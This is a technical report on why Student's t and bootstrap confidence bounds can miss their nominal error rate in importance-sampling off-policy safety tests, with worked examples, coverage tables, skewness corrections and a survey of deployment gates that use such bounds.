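# Undercoverage of Student's t and bootstrap confidence bounds in importance-sampling safety tests

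## What an off-policy safety test does and what δ promises

Off-policy evaluation uses records of one decision rule in use to estimate how well a different rule would perform. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies sequences of decisions, calls such a rule a policy. In every situation, a policy gives each possible action a probability. It may choose which advertisement a visitor sees, or whether a bus leaves its route to collect a passenger. An organisation that runs one policy and is considering another would like some assurance before it switches. Its logs contain only indirect evidence about the new policy (π_e), because they record what happened under the old one (π_b).

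An off-policy safety test uses logged data to decide whether to approve a new policy. The tester computes a lower bound L, a number meant to lie below the new policy's true expected performance, and approves the policy if L is at least some threshold, often the old policy's performance. If the concern is a cost or a harm, the tester computes an upper bound U, meant to lie above the true expected cost, and approves the policy if U is at most the permitted limit. Either bound can fall on the wrong side of the true value. The user chooses in advance how often to tolerate this error, and this nominal error rate, δ, is commonly 0.05. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, proposed a lower bound for this purpose when most methods returned an estimate with no measure of its accuracy.

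Many testers compute L or U with Student's t or the bootstrap, two general-purpose statistical methods. On this kind of logged data, bounds from either method can miss the true value with probability greater than δ, a failure called undercoverage.

### From log to verdict

An episode is one complete run of the process, such as a bus trip or a customer's series of visits, and the log lists its situations, actions and rewards in order. The episode's return G is the sum of its rewards. The tester rescales G to between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest totals the process allows, and does the same with a cost C. A policy's expected return is its average G over infinitely many episodes.

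Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, separate the search for a policy from its test. They search freely on a training set of one fifth of the episodes and choose a single candidate, favouring policies that look likely to pass. They then compute L for that candidate once, on the remaining four fifths. If L reaches the threshold, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place.

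Testing only one candidate matters. Suppose the tester tried two policies on the same test set and accepted whichever passed. Each could pass wrongly with probability δ, so the chance that at least one does can be as high as 2δ. With twenty candidates and δ = 0.05 the same sum reaches 1, which is no protection at all. (Thomas and colleagues bend their own rule in a version of the algorithm that runs repeatedly and reuses test episodes from earlier rounds. They expect the resulting error to be small beside the caution of their most conservative bound. That may well be right, but it gives no comfort to someone who has swapped in a tighter bound with less caution to spare.)

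### Importance weights

The test episodes came from the old policy, so their plain average return describes the old policy. The tester corrects for this with an importance weight w for each episode: the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one, multiplied over the steps. For an episode with T steps, where the policy took action a_t in situation s_t,

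w = [π_e(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_e(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)].

The chance of seeing a given episode also depends on how the world responds to each action. The probabilities of those responses are the same under both policies and cancel from the ratio, so the tester can compute w without a model of the world. The weighted return is X = w·G, and the weighted cost is X = w·C.

If the old policy can take every action that the new policy takes, X is unbiased: its mean is exactly the new policy's expected return. Write P_b(h) and P_e(h) for the probabilities of an episode h under the two policies, and sum over all the episodes that the old policy can produce:

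E_b[X] = Σ P_b(h) · [P_e(h) / P_b(h)] · G(h)

= Σ P_e(h) · G(h) = E_e[G].

The same argument with G replaced by 1 gives the weights a mean of 1.

If the new policy sometimes takes an action that the old policy never takes, the sum leaves those episodes out. Since G is never negative, the mean of X is then at or below the true expected return. Thomas (2015) proved this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning* and concluded that a valid lower bound on the mean of X is still a valid lower bound on the new policy's performance. The same underestimate is dangerous when G is a cost, because a valid upper bound on the mean of X can be far below the true expected cost. For example, suppose that in one episode out of five the new policy takes an action the old policy never takes, at a cost of 1, and that every other episode costs 0. The true expected cost is 0.2, but every weighted cost in the log is 0, however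 large the log is.

### What δ covers

The new policy is fixed by the time the test begins, because the search used other episodes. Its expected return is a fixed number too, though nobody knows it. What varies is the log: another month of customers would have produced other episodes and another L. The guarantee that a tester wants is

Pr(L ≤ E_e[G]) ≥ 1 − δ,

with the probability running over all the logs that the old policy might have generated.

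Thomas reports that people often misread this, and gives the example of a researcher who computes L = 0.8 with δ = 0.05 for an executive. The researcher can correctly call 0.8 a 95% confidence lower bound on the policy's performance, but it would be wrong to say that the policy will perform at 0.8 or better with probability 0.95. Once the log has been collected, that statement is either true or false, because nothing in it is random.

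The real error rate is the share of repeated data sets in which the bound falls on the wrong side of the true mean, and coverage is one minus that share. Undercoverage means that the real error rate is above δ. Researchers cannot measure this rate from a single log, so they use simulations, where they know the true mean and can generate thousands of logs.

δ accounts only for chance variation in the sample. Thomas and colleagues point out that their guarantees assume a stationary process, meaning that the new policy will face the same environment that produced the log. If customers have changed their habits since then, the guarantee is only approximate, whichever bound the tester used.

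### Bound errors and false approvals

A false approval is the approval of a policy that violates the threshold, and it is a narrower event than a bound error. In a return test, a false approval occurs when the true expected return is below the threshold but L is at or above it, so L exceeds the true value. Every false approval therefore involves a bound error, and the false approval rate cannot exceed the bound's real error rate. The same holds for a cost test with the inequalities reversed.

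A wrong bound does not always lead to a wrong decision. Suppose the threshold is 0.70. If the true return is 0.66 and L is 0.68, the bound is too high, but the policy still fails the test. If the true return is 0.75 and L is 0.78, the bound is again too high, but the policy passes, as it should.

For this reason, a low rate of false approvals is only weak evidence about coverage. Thomas and colleagues counted false approvals on three problems with δ = 0.05. They found none in a small gridworld, where an agent walks between squares, or in a digital marketing task, and a rate below 0.6% in Mountain Car, a standard problem about driving an underpowered car up a hill. Those are good results for the whole procedure, but the search favours candidates that look better than the threshold, and a candidate that really is better cannot cause a false approval, however bad its bound.

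δ does not limit the share of approved policies that are bad. Suppose a company tests 1,000 candidates, each on fresh data, and the true performance of 900 of them is below the threshold. With a 5% false approval rate, 45 of those 900 pass. If the test is so cautious that only 30 of the 100 good candidates pass, 60% of the approvals are false, even though each test's false approval rate is within its δ.

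### Why the weights become so unequal

The difficulty comes from multiplying the probability ratios at each step to get an episode's weight. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two possible actions, A and B, at each step. The old policy chooses each action with probability 0.5, and the new policy chooses A with probability 0.9. Every A in a logged episode then multiplies its weight by 1.8, and every B multiplies it by 0.2. A typical logged episode, with ten of each, has a weight of about 0.00004. An episode of twenty A's has a weight of about 127,000. The new policy would produce that episode 12% of the time, but the old policy produces it about once in a million episodes, so a log of 10,000 episodes has roughly a 1% chance of containing it. The weights still have an expected value of 1, with a standard deviation of about 141.

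Thomas shows the same pattern in a gridworld where episodes can last 100 steps, using 500,000 episodes logged under a policy that picks among four directions at random. About 70% of the weighted returns were close to zero and the largest was 68.261, although no actual return exceeds 1. Their average, 0.900, matched the true value to three decimals, but with only a few episodes the average is usually too low and occasionally far too high.

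For a harder pair of policies in the same gridworld, even four million logged episodes were too few for an accurate estimate. One particular episode occurs about half the time under the new policy but has a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ under the old one. It accounts for more than half of the mean of X, and Thomas never saw it in the log, so the average of the weighted returns stayed far below the true mean. An average that is too low tends to make L too cautious in a return test, but in a cost test with the same weights it would tend to make U too small, which is unsafe.

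These weights are extremely skewed but bounded. If episodes have at most T steps and the old policy gives every relevant action a probability of at least ε, no weight can exceed (1/ε)ᵀ. In the gridworld, with four directions and 100 steps, that bound is 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Bounded weights have finite variance, so by the central limit theorem, the average of enough weighted returns is nearly normally distributed. However, this may require more episodes than anyone will ever log.

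Even that assurance can fail when actions are continuous. If the old policy draws its action from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the new policy draws from one with the same mean and a variance of 2 or more, the weights still have a mean of 1 but their variance is infinite. The usual central limit theorem then does not apply, and the error rate of a t or bootstrap bound may never reach δ however much data is collected, whereas with bounded weights enough data would bring it there.

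### Exact and approximate bounds

An exact bound is proven to have an error rate of at most δ at every sample size. Such proofs use concentration inequalities, which limit how far an average can stray from its mean without assuming a particular shape for the data's distribution. An approximate bound's error rate only approaches δ as the data grow. Student's t treats the average of the weighted returns as normally distributed, and the bootstrap estimates the distribution of that average by resampling the log. People use approximate bounds because exact ones generally need many more episodes before L rises high enough for a good policy to pass.

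Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "safe" if the probability that it returns a policy below the threshold is at most δ, however the user tunes it, with no assumption beyond the standard model of a stationary environment. A "semi-safe" algorithm would be safe except that it makes a "false but reasonable assumption", such as the normality of the average. Their procedure is safe with a concentration inequality and semi-safe with Student's t or the bootstrap. The definition of semi-safe does not limit the size of the error. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the weights, and in the harder gridworld pair above it would be badly wrong.

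Proposals for pre-deployment checks now use both kinds of bound. In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) advises operators to compute a confidence interval for the new policy's value and to deploy only if the interval is narrow and lies above the old policy's value. Otherwise they should collect more data or keep the old policy.

In *Hi-CoLA*, Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose a "deploy-or-not certificate" for buses that can leave their fixed route on request. They use an exact bound with δ = 0.1 and keep candidate policies close to the old one so that the weights stay moderate. Their procedure computes the bound for many candidates on one log, trains a neural network to predict it, and then adjusts the policy to raise the prediction. It has no final test on held-back episodes, so the bound's proof does not apply to the final policy. They ran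 their trials in simulation, including one modelled on a Chicago bus route.

Some gates for language-model systems use approximate bounds. Iscan (2026), in *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents*, describes a memory of past bug fixes for AI programmers. A learned rule for choosing among the stored fixes may enter a limited live trial only if a 95% bootstrap lower bound on its value exceeds the current rule's value by a margin and the rule passes checks on logged support and false positives. Iscan reports that the evidence does not yet support deploying a learned rule. The current rule picks its top-ranked fix with probability one, so the gate also has a support problem like the one described earlier. For the other fixes, the estimate relies on a model of the reward, and resampling the log cannot expose an error in that model.

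*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) covers systems that draw N answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. Its rule chooses an N above 1 only if a lower bound on the improvement over a single answer is positive. Because the method evaluates every N on the same data, it uses simultaneous bounds, which account for the multiple comparisons. Thomas and colleagues would instead test one candidate on held-out data. The no-harm guarantee is asymptotic, so the true error rate may exceed δ at any finite sample size.

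## Computing Student's t and bootstrap bounds, and the case for using them

Student's t and the bootstrap both start from the weighted returns of the n test episodes, X_i = w_i·G_i, or from the weighted costs in a cost test.

A small example shows how the procedures differ. Suppose a log has 20 episodes. Nineteen of the weighted returns lie very close to 0.2, spread evenly on either side of it, and the twentieth, from an episode with a large weight, is 6.2. The average is 0.5, and that one episode accounts for more than half of it.

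### Student's t

1. Compute the average, X̄ = ΣX_i / n.
2. Compute the sample standard deviation, s = √[Σ(X_i − X̄)² / (n − 1)].
3. Look up t, the value that a Student's t variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom stays below with probability 1 − δ. (This is tinv in MATLAB and t.ppf in Python's SciPy library.)
4. The bounds are L = X̄ − t·s/√n and U = X̄ + t·s/√n.

In the small log, s is 1.34, s/√n is 0.30, and t is 1.729 for δ = 0.05. This gives L = −0.02 and U = 1.02. These bounds add no information because the expected return must lie between 0 and 1.

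These bounds are one-sided and put all of δ at one end. A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% at each end, so its lower end is a one-sided bound with δ = 0.025. The two are easy to confuse when an interval comes from a statistics package.

The method assumes that X̄ is normally distributed. For independent draws from one distribution, this is exactly true only if each X_i is normal, and weighted returns cannot be normal because they are never negative. The assumption is therefore justified by the central limit theorem. Thomas mentions the common rule that 30 observations are enough, and adds that a log may hold thousands or even hundreds of thousands of episodes, which makes normality "quite reasonable".

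Whether it does depends on the skewness γ, which is the third central moment divided by the cubed standard deviation. Skewness is zero for a normal distribution and large when a few values lie far above the rest. The average of n values has skewness γ/√n. In the previous section's 20-step example, the weights have a skewness of about 730. Averaging 30 of them reduces it to about 133, and averaging 100,000 reduces it to 2.3, which is still slightly more than the skewness of an exponential distribution. For a process with two or three steps and similar policies, 100,000 episodes would be ample.

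### The percentile bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the normal curve with a simulation based on the log.

1. Draw n episodes from the log at random, with replacement, keeping each episode's weight and return together.
2. Average the weighted returns in this resample.
3. Do this B times and sort the B averages from smallest to largest.
4. L is the average at rank δ(B + 1), and U is the average at rank (1 − δ)(B + 1).

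With B = 1,999 and δ = 0.05, these are the 100th and the 1,900th. Carpenter and Bithell (2000), in *Bootstrap confidence intervals*, a guide for medical statisticians, report that most practitioners suggest between 1,000 and 2,000 resamples for 90% to 95% intervals, and note that using 999 or 1,999 makes the ranks whole numbers. Thomas and colleagues use 2,000. A larger B reduces only the simulation noise, which is usually much smaller than the error from treating the log as the whole population.

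In the small log, a resampled average is about 0.2, plus 0.3 for each time the large episode appears. That episode is absent from 36% of resamples, so L is 0.20. It appears three or more times in about 8%, so U is 1.10. No resample can contain an episode that the log lacks, so U cannot exceed the largest logged X.

The percentile method assumes that some increasing transformation would make the estimate normal, centred on the true value, and equally spread whatever that value is. The transformation need not be known, and X̄ itself need not be normal. Carpenter and Bithell warn that for many problems no such transformation exists, and that the error is often substantial when the estimate's distribution is far from symmetric. Hesterberg (2015), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, adds that percentile intervals are less accurate than t intervals in small samples but more accurate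 in larger ones.

### The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap

The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, or BCa, uses the same sorted averages but reads them off at different ranks. Two constants decide which.

1. Produce and sort B resampled averages as before.
2. Find the share p of them that lie below X̄, and set the bias constant z0 = Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If exactly half lie below, z0 is zero.
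3. For each episode i, compute y_i, the average of the weighted returns without that episode. With ȳ the mean of the y_i, the acceleration is a = Σ(ȳ − y_i)³ / (6·[Σ(ȳ − y_i)²]^(3/2)).
4. Let z = Φ⁻¹(1 − δ), which is 1.645 for δ = 0.05, and compute the adjusted quantiles:

   q_L = Φ( z0 + (z0 − z) / (1 − a(z0 − z)) )

   q_U = Φ( z0 + (z0 + z) / (1 − a(z0 + z)) )

5. L is the average at rank q_L(B + 1), and U is the one at rank q_U(B + 1).

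If z0 and a are both zero, q_L is δ and q_U is 1 − δ, and BCa reduces to the percentile method.

The ranks are seldom whole numbers, so step 5 needs interpolation. Write q for the quantile, k for the whole part of q(B + 1), and ξ_k for the kth smallest average. Carpenter and Bithell's formula is

ξ_k + (ξ_{k+1} − ξ_k) · [Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(k/(B+1))] / [Φ⁻¹((k+1)/(B+1)) − Φ⁻¹(k/(B+1))].

The pseudocode that Thomas and colleagues adapted from this guide starts its last line from X̄ instead of ξ_k. This looks like a misprint, and anyone coding the method should use the formula above.

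For an average, the leave-one-out step simplifies, and a is the skewness of the logged X_i divided by 6√n. However extreme the weights, a cannot exceed 1/6, so a log dominated by a single weight of a thousand gets almost the same acceleration as a log dominated by a single weight of a million.

In the small log, 55% of the resampled averages lie below X̄, so z0 is about 0.12. The value of a is 0.154, which is close to the ceiling. The adjusted quantiles are 13% and 99.4% instead of 5% and 95%.

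| Method | L | U |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t | −0.02 | 1.02 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| BCa | 0.20 | 1.40 |

With a threshold of 0.15 on the return, the t test would reject the policy and both bootstrap tests would approve it. The log is not enough to tell which verdict is right. For a cost, BCa gives the most cautious bound of the three. This is typical because positive skewness moves both BCa quantiles up, which makes L less cautious and U more cautious.

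Resample averages that tie with X̄ need careful counting. If the nineteen small values were all exactly 0.2, every resample with one copy of the large episode would have an average equal to X̄. Counting only the averages strictly below X̄ would then give a z0 of −0.36, and U would drop from 1.40 to 0.80. Counting half of the ties as below X̄ restores U. Such ties can easily occur in logs where most returns are exactly zero, such as records of whether visitors clicked.

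BCa still assumes a normalising transformation, but it allows the estimate to be off-centre and its spread to change steadily with the true value. The constant z0 measures how far off-centre the estimate is, and a measures how fast the spread changes. Carpenter and Bithell caution that BCa's coverage can be erratic when δ is below about 0.025, a range that includes the δ of 0.01 a tester might choose for extra safety.

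### Self-normalised estimates

Many evaluators prefer the self-normalised estimate, Σw_i·G_i / Σw_i, because it varies much less from log to log than X̄ does. But it is a ratio of two sums, not an average of independent terms, so the t formula does not apply to it directly. Thomas saw no clear way to use the t formula with this estimate without bootstrapping the estimate's variance. A standard large-sample formula gives its standard error as √[Σw_i²(G_i − m)²] / Σw_i, where m is the estimate, but this adds another approximation on top of assuming normality.

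The bootstrap needs only a small change, which is to recompute the ratio in each resample. For BCa, the leave-one-out values should be ratios too. Carpenter and Bithell's general version works this way, but Thomas's pseudocode for this case still averages the X_i at that step. Thomas recommends BCa with a self-normalised estimate for approximate tests. In small samples, this estimate is biased toward the old policy's performance, and z0 does not remove that bias.

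### The case for semi-safe tests

Thomas advises readers to think of t and BCa as designed to give an error rate of about δ, not to keep it below δ. Thomas and colleagues make a three-part argument for using them anyway.

The most practical reason to use Student's t and bootstrap bounds is that they need far less data than exact bounds. In the Mountain Car problem, a test using the BCa bootstrap bound could approve improved policies with as few as 50 logged episodes, while a test using the exact bound never approved a change with that much data. A test that rejects nearly everything leaves the old policy in place, along with any harm it does, and tempts people to skip testing.

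But needing less data is an advantage only if the two bounds are equally reliable. Raising δ from 0.05 to 0.20 would also reduce the data an exact bound needs, but only by allowing more errors. If a BCa bound computed at δ = 0.05 has a real error rate of 0.20, it allows the same increase in errors without the user knowing. The reduction in data is also greatest in small logs, where the approximations have the least support. Of those 50 episodes, the procedure sets aside 10 for the search and computes the bound from the other 40.

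Thomas and colleagues also write that BCa bounds are reliable enough to be commonplace in high-risk applications such as analysing medical research, and they cite two studies that predict coronary heart disease. In such a cohort study each patient typically counts once, or nearly so, whereas an episode in the earlier 20-step example could count 127,000 times as much as the average one. The record of BCa in ordinary medical samples is therefore little evidence of how it performs with large importance weights, and its common use does not show how often its bounds hold.

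In their guide for medical statisticians, Carpenter and Bithell are more cautious, writing that BCa "cannot be relied on" as the confidence level rises and the sample shrinks. With five observations from an exponential distribution, their 99% BCa interval lay entirely below the true mean 180 times, where they expected about 50. Underestimating the mean is the dangerous error when the mean is a cost, and it occurred this often with a skewness of only 2.

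Evaluating a new treatment policy from old medical records can produce extreme weights. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied 44,894 stroke patients in a Korean registry, with two treatment decisions per patient and six options. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients who would carry the same information, was 0.21% of the total, or about 94 people. Rhee concluded that this ruled out importance sampling, so the study offers no precedent for trusting BCa when weights are extreme.

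The remaining argument is that exact and approximate tests both assume a stationary process, and in practice conditions drift. Thomas and colleagues suggest that when conditions drift, the false assumption of normality may be minor compared with the false assumption of stationarity. This argument has some force, because an organisation that waits two extra years to collect enough episodes for an exact bound may find that its customers have changed and that it would have done better with a rougher bound on fresh data.

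However, the errors from two false assumptions can add up. If conditions have worsened since the log was collected, the true return is lower than it was, and an L that was already too high is now further above it. With an exact bound, the tester can correct for drift separately. Suppose there is good reason to think that the expected return has fallen by no more than 0.02. Subtracting 0.02 from an exact L gives a bound on today's return with an error rate still at most δ. If the tester instead subtracts 0.02 from a t bound whose real error rate is 15%, the result may still be wrong 15% of the time.

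The usual remedy for drift is to rely on recent data, and Thomas and colleagues note that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day to keep up with change. But a tester who keeps only recent episodes has a smaller n, which makes the average less nearly normal. Whether drift or non-normality is the bigger problem depends on the application, and Thomas and colleagues did not compare their effects.

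Rhee's study shows that a t-test can miss an error unrelated to the quality of the confidence bound. Rhee rejected importance weights and instead evaluated the learned policy with a fitted model of long-term outcomes, finding a small improvement over the physicians' choices (p = 0.048). However, the outcome score partly reflected how ill patients had been on arrival. After Rhee removed that component, the improvement fell from 0.0069 to 0.0033 and p rose to 0.132. A better confidence bound would not have caught this error, so a tester has to check the outcome score as well as the bound.

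I think Student's t and bootstrap bounds are best justified for short episodes, similar policies and large logs, where the weights are moderate and the normal approximation is good. But an exact bound also needs less data in those conditions, so the approximate bounds have less of an advantage over it. Their advantage is largest with long episodes and a small log, where they are also least justified.

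### Use since 2015

The group that proposed semi-safe tests continued to use them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) describe Adobe's work on systems that choose advertisements and tutorials over many visits by the same person. They offer t, BCa and exact lower bounds, still call the first two semi-safe, and describe all three as viable ways to get performance guarantees from historical data. In most applications they weight each reward only by the probability ratios up to that step, which reduces the variance. During training, they also use the bounds to keep the best policy found so far on a validation set, and they hold back a separate test set for the final evaluation.

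Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, use the bootstrap to decide when to deploy a new policy. In each round, their system receives 300 new Mountain Car episodes, trains on 20 of them and uses the rest to compute a 95% lower bound, usually with 2,000 resamples. It deploys the new policy once the bound exceeds the old policy's estimated return. Radi and colleagues repeat the medical argument, citing another study of coronary risk.

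When Radi and colleagues used self-normalised weights, their test never detected that a learned policy had become better than the old one. It did detect improvement when they used estimates that relied on a learned model of the environment, in one case by the fourth round. They draw fresh episodes every round to avoid the multiple comparisons problem. This prevents data reuse, but each round is still another chance to make a mistake. If all ten candidates in a ten-round run were worse than the threshold and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be about 40%.

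Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train a language model on human preferences and then test it on held-back prompts. A separate cost model scores how harmful each response is, and the trained model passes only if a t upper bound on its average score is within the limit. Their safety theorem assumes that the scores are normally distributed, and they offer Hoeffding's inequality, an exact bound for scores with a known range, as an alternative. They also assume that users' prompts won't change after deployment.

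Student's t is much better suited to this setting than to an off-policy test, because the new model generates its own responses and the scores need no importance weights. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, every candidate passed and none was unsafe. That is reassuring about the candidates, but a poor bound would have given the same result if all of them were well within the limit.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) uses Hoeffding's inequality for its main results because its guarantee is exact, and adds bootstrap intervals as a less conservative supplement.

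Medical researchers now use the bootstrap to evaluate policies built on language models. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, and a second model choose among the proposals. On held-out patient records, they estimate that this policy's value exceeds the clinicians' by 0.214, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 0.091 to 0.300. Their estimate combines a learned outcome model with importance ratios, some of which they clip. Resampling the patients measures how much the estimate varies from sample to sample, but it cannot reveal a bias from the clipping or the outcome model that is present in every resample.

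## Why the real error rate differs from δ

Suppose a system makes one decision per episode and one action is harmful. The old policy takes that action in 1% of episodes and the new policy takes it in 10%. The cost is 1 if a policy takes the harmful action and 0 otherwise, so the new policy's true expected cost is 0.1. A tester has 100 logged episodes and wants an upper bound on this cost with δ = 0.05.

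A harmful episode has an importance weight of 0.1/0.01 = 10, so its weighted cost X is 10. Any other episode has a weight of 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, but its cost is 0, so X is 0. The mean of X is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which equals the probability of harm under the policy being tested.

The chance that the log contains no harmful episode is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. In such a log every X is 0, so the average, the standard deviation s, and the t upper bound are all 0. The bootstrap bounds are also 0, because every resample contains only zeros. The tester would report, with nominal 95% confidence, that the new policy never does harm.

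A single harmful episode raises the t bound to 0.27, which is above 0.1. The real error rate is therefore 36.6%, about seven times δ. The false approval rate would also be 36.6% if the permitted cost were 0.05.

If the same numbers are returns instead, the rare action earns 1 and the tester wants a lower bound. The t lower bound exceeds 0.1 only if the log contains at least five of the rare episodes, which happens in 0.3% of logs because only about one is expected. With the same data set, formula and δ, the error rate is therefore seven times too high in one direction and about fifteen times too low in the other.

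### Why more episodes can make the bound worse

With 299 episodes, the chance of a log without harm falls just below 5%. The t upper bound still fails in 19.9% of logs of that size, because a log with exactly one harmful episode now gives a bound of 0.089, which is also too low.

For a log with one harmful episode, the t upper bound is exactly 10(1 + t)/n, which is just above 0.1 at n = 265 and just below it at n = 266. One extra episode therefore raises the real error rate from 7.0% to 25.4%. The rate then falls slowly as n grows, until it jumps again at n = 433, when the bound for logs with two harmful episodes also drops below 0.1.

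| Episodes | t upper bound fails | t lower bound fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6% | 0.3% |
| 265 | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| 266 | 25.4% | 1.9% |
| 299 | 19.9% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,003 | 12.7% | 2.7% |

The 6.6% error rate at 1,000 episodes is close to δ largely by luck. Six harmful episodes give an upper bound of 0.1002 in a log of 1,000 episodes, but the bound drops below 0.1, to 0.0999, in a log of 1,003.

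The same sawtooth appears in the textbook 95% interval for a proportion, whose coverage Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) computed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. With a true proportion of 0.005, coverage climbs to 94.5% at n = 591 and drops to 79.2% at n = 592. It recovers to 94.8% by n = 953 and drops to 85.2% at n = 954. A count can take only whole values, so the bound can take only certain values, and the error rate jumps whenever one of them crosses the true value. Weighted costs behave this way whenever the outcome is yes or no and the weights take few values. With long episodes and varied returns, the jumps mostly disappear, leaving a smooth error that comes from skewness. Brown and colleagues found that the error from these jumps is larger than the skewness error in two-sided intervals, but they note that the skewness error can be larger in one-sided intervals.

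### What skewness does to the t statistic

The t bounds rely on the ratio (X̄ − μ)/(s/√n), where μ is the true mean, having a Student's t distribution. An Edgeworth expansion corrects a normal approximation with a series of terms in powers of 1/√n, and the first of them depends on skewness. Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall*, reproduces the one-sided version that the statistician Peter Hall published in 1988. In this report's terms it gives

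error rate of U ≈ δ + γ(2z² + 1)φ(z) / (6√n)

error rate of L ≈ δ − γ(2z² + 1)φ(z) / (6√n)

where γ is the skewness of X, z is the normal quantile for 1 − δ, and φ is the standard normal density. Hall wrote the formula for bounds that use z in place of the t quantile, but the difference between the two quantiles affects only later terms.

For δ = 0.05, z is 1.645 and φ(z) is 0.103, so the shift is 0.11γ/√n, or about 11γ/√n percentage points. Keeping the shift within one percentage point requires n to be at least about 121γ². Hoglund (1991), in *Bounds for the Sample Size to Justify Normal Approximation of the Confidence Level*, gives the same figure as a rule for choosing a sample size. He adds that the rule approximates the required size and includes no safety margin.

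A smaller δ makes the relative error larger. At δ = 0.01 the shift is about 5.3γ/√n percentage points, roughly half the shift at δ = 0.05, but the nominal error rate is only a fifth as large. If γ/√n is 0.2, a nominal 5% upper bound has a real error rate near 7.2%, while a nominal 1% bound has one near 2.1%, about double its nominal rate.

The two shifts have opposite signs, so they cancel in a two-sided interval. For data from an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2, Hoglund's rules require 90 observations to bring the total error of a 95% t interval within one percentage point of nominal, and 1,144 to bring the error in each tail within half a point. A two-sided interval can therefore have nearly the right coverage while almost all of its errors fall on one side. Owen wrote his note because the plain t interval had performed surprisingly well in a simulation study, better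 than two bootstrap intervals. But that result was for two-sided 95% intervals, and a safety test uses only one end of the interval.

*Beyond Normality* (2025) warns that in online A/B tests, which compare two groups of users, the false positive rate of a t-test departs from its nominal value when the normal approximation fails. But if the groups are equally large and their data have the same distribution, the skewness of the two averages cancels in the difference. An off-policy test compares one average with a fixed threshold, so the skewness of that average remains, and experience with A/B tests is a poor guide to the test's error rate.

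### Why the average and the deviation err together

With positive skewness, the average of the X values is usually a little low and occasionally far too high. The direction of the shift may seem backwards, because one might expect the far-too-high averages to make the lower bound too high.

If the tester knew the true standard deviation, which is 0.995 in the example of harmful actions, the upper bound from 100 episodes would be X̄ + 0.164. This is above the true mean of 0.1 even when X̄ is 0, so the upper bound would never fail. The lower bound would fail in every log with three or more harmful episodes, which is 7.9% of logs.

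In practice, the tester must estimate the mean and the standard deviation from the same log, and the same few episodes determine both estimates. If the log happens to lack large values, X̄ is too low and s is too small, so the upper bound adds too small a margin to an estimate that is already too low. If the log has too many large values, X̄ is too high, but s is also too large, so the lower bound subtracts enough to compensate. In large samples the correlation between X̄ and s² is γ/√(κ + 2), where κ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of how much the extreme values contribute. In the example of harmful actions this correlation is 1, because the number of harmful episodes determines both X̄ and s².

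When the standard deviation is known, the correction term in Hoglund is γ(z² − 1)/6. For the t statistic, which uses an estimated standard deviation, the term is γ(2z² + 1)/6 with the opposite sign. At δ = 0.05, the first term raises the lower bound's error rate by about 3γ/√n percentage points, while the second raises the upper bound's error rate by 11γ/√n percentage points.

### Where the formula stops working

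In the harmful-actions example, γ is 9.85, so the formula predicts upper-bound error rates of 15.9% at 100 episodes, 11.3% at 299 and 8.4% at 1,000. The true rates are 36.6%, 19.9% and 6.6%. For the lower bound, it gives impossible negative error rates when n is below about 470. The formula gets the direction of the difference from δ right throughout, but the size is badly wrong in small logs.

Part of the discrepancy comes from further terms in the series. At δ = 0.05, the next term adds roughly (0.092γ² + 0.004κ)/n to the error rate of each bound. To ignore this term, Hoglund requires n to be large compared with a quantity he calculates from γ and κ. For the harmful actions this quantity is about 73, so a log of 100 episodes is far too small and a log of 1,000 is passable. With the extra term, the predicted error rates at 1,000 episodes become 9.4% for the upper bound and 2.5% for the lower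 bound. The first is close to midway between the 6.6% and 12.7% on either side of the nearby jump, and the second is close to the true rate of 2.6%.

The smooth formula also leaves out the jumps. It assumes that X has a continuous component, but the weighted costs here take only two values. Hoglund shows, for intervals with a known standard deviation, that data with evenly spaced values add an error that depends on the gap between neighbouring values and also shrinks only as 1/√n. The 121γ² rule gives about 11,700 episodes for this example, and the jumps make even that number too low.

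The formula also needs γ, which the tester usually doesn't know but can estimate from the log to correct the bound. *Second Order Accurate One-Sided Bounds*, a page of lecture material with simulation code, does this for a lower bound. For an upper bound, the same correction replaces z with z + γ̂(2z² + 1)/(6√n), where γ̂ is the skewness of the logged values. In a log of 299 episodes with one harmful episode, it raises the upper bound from 0.089 to 0.124, and the error rate falls from 19.9% to 5.0%. But the tester cannot tell how skewed the weighted costs are from a log that lacks the rare episodes. In a log of 100 episodes without harm, for example, all the values are equal, so there is no skewness to estimate and the correction does nothing. The correction is also limited in size, because γ̂ cannot exceed about √n. At δ = 0.05, it can add at most 1.07 to z.

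### The gamma simulation

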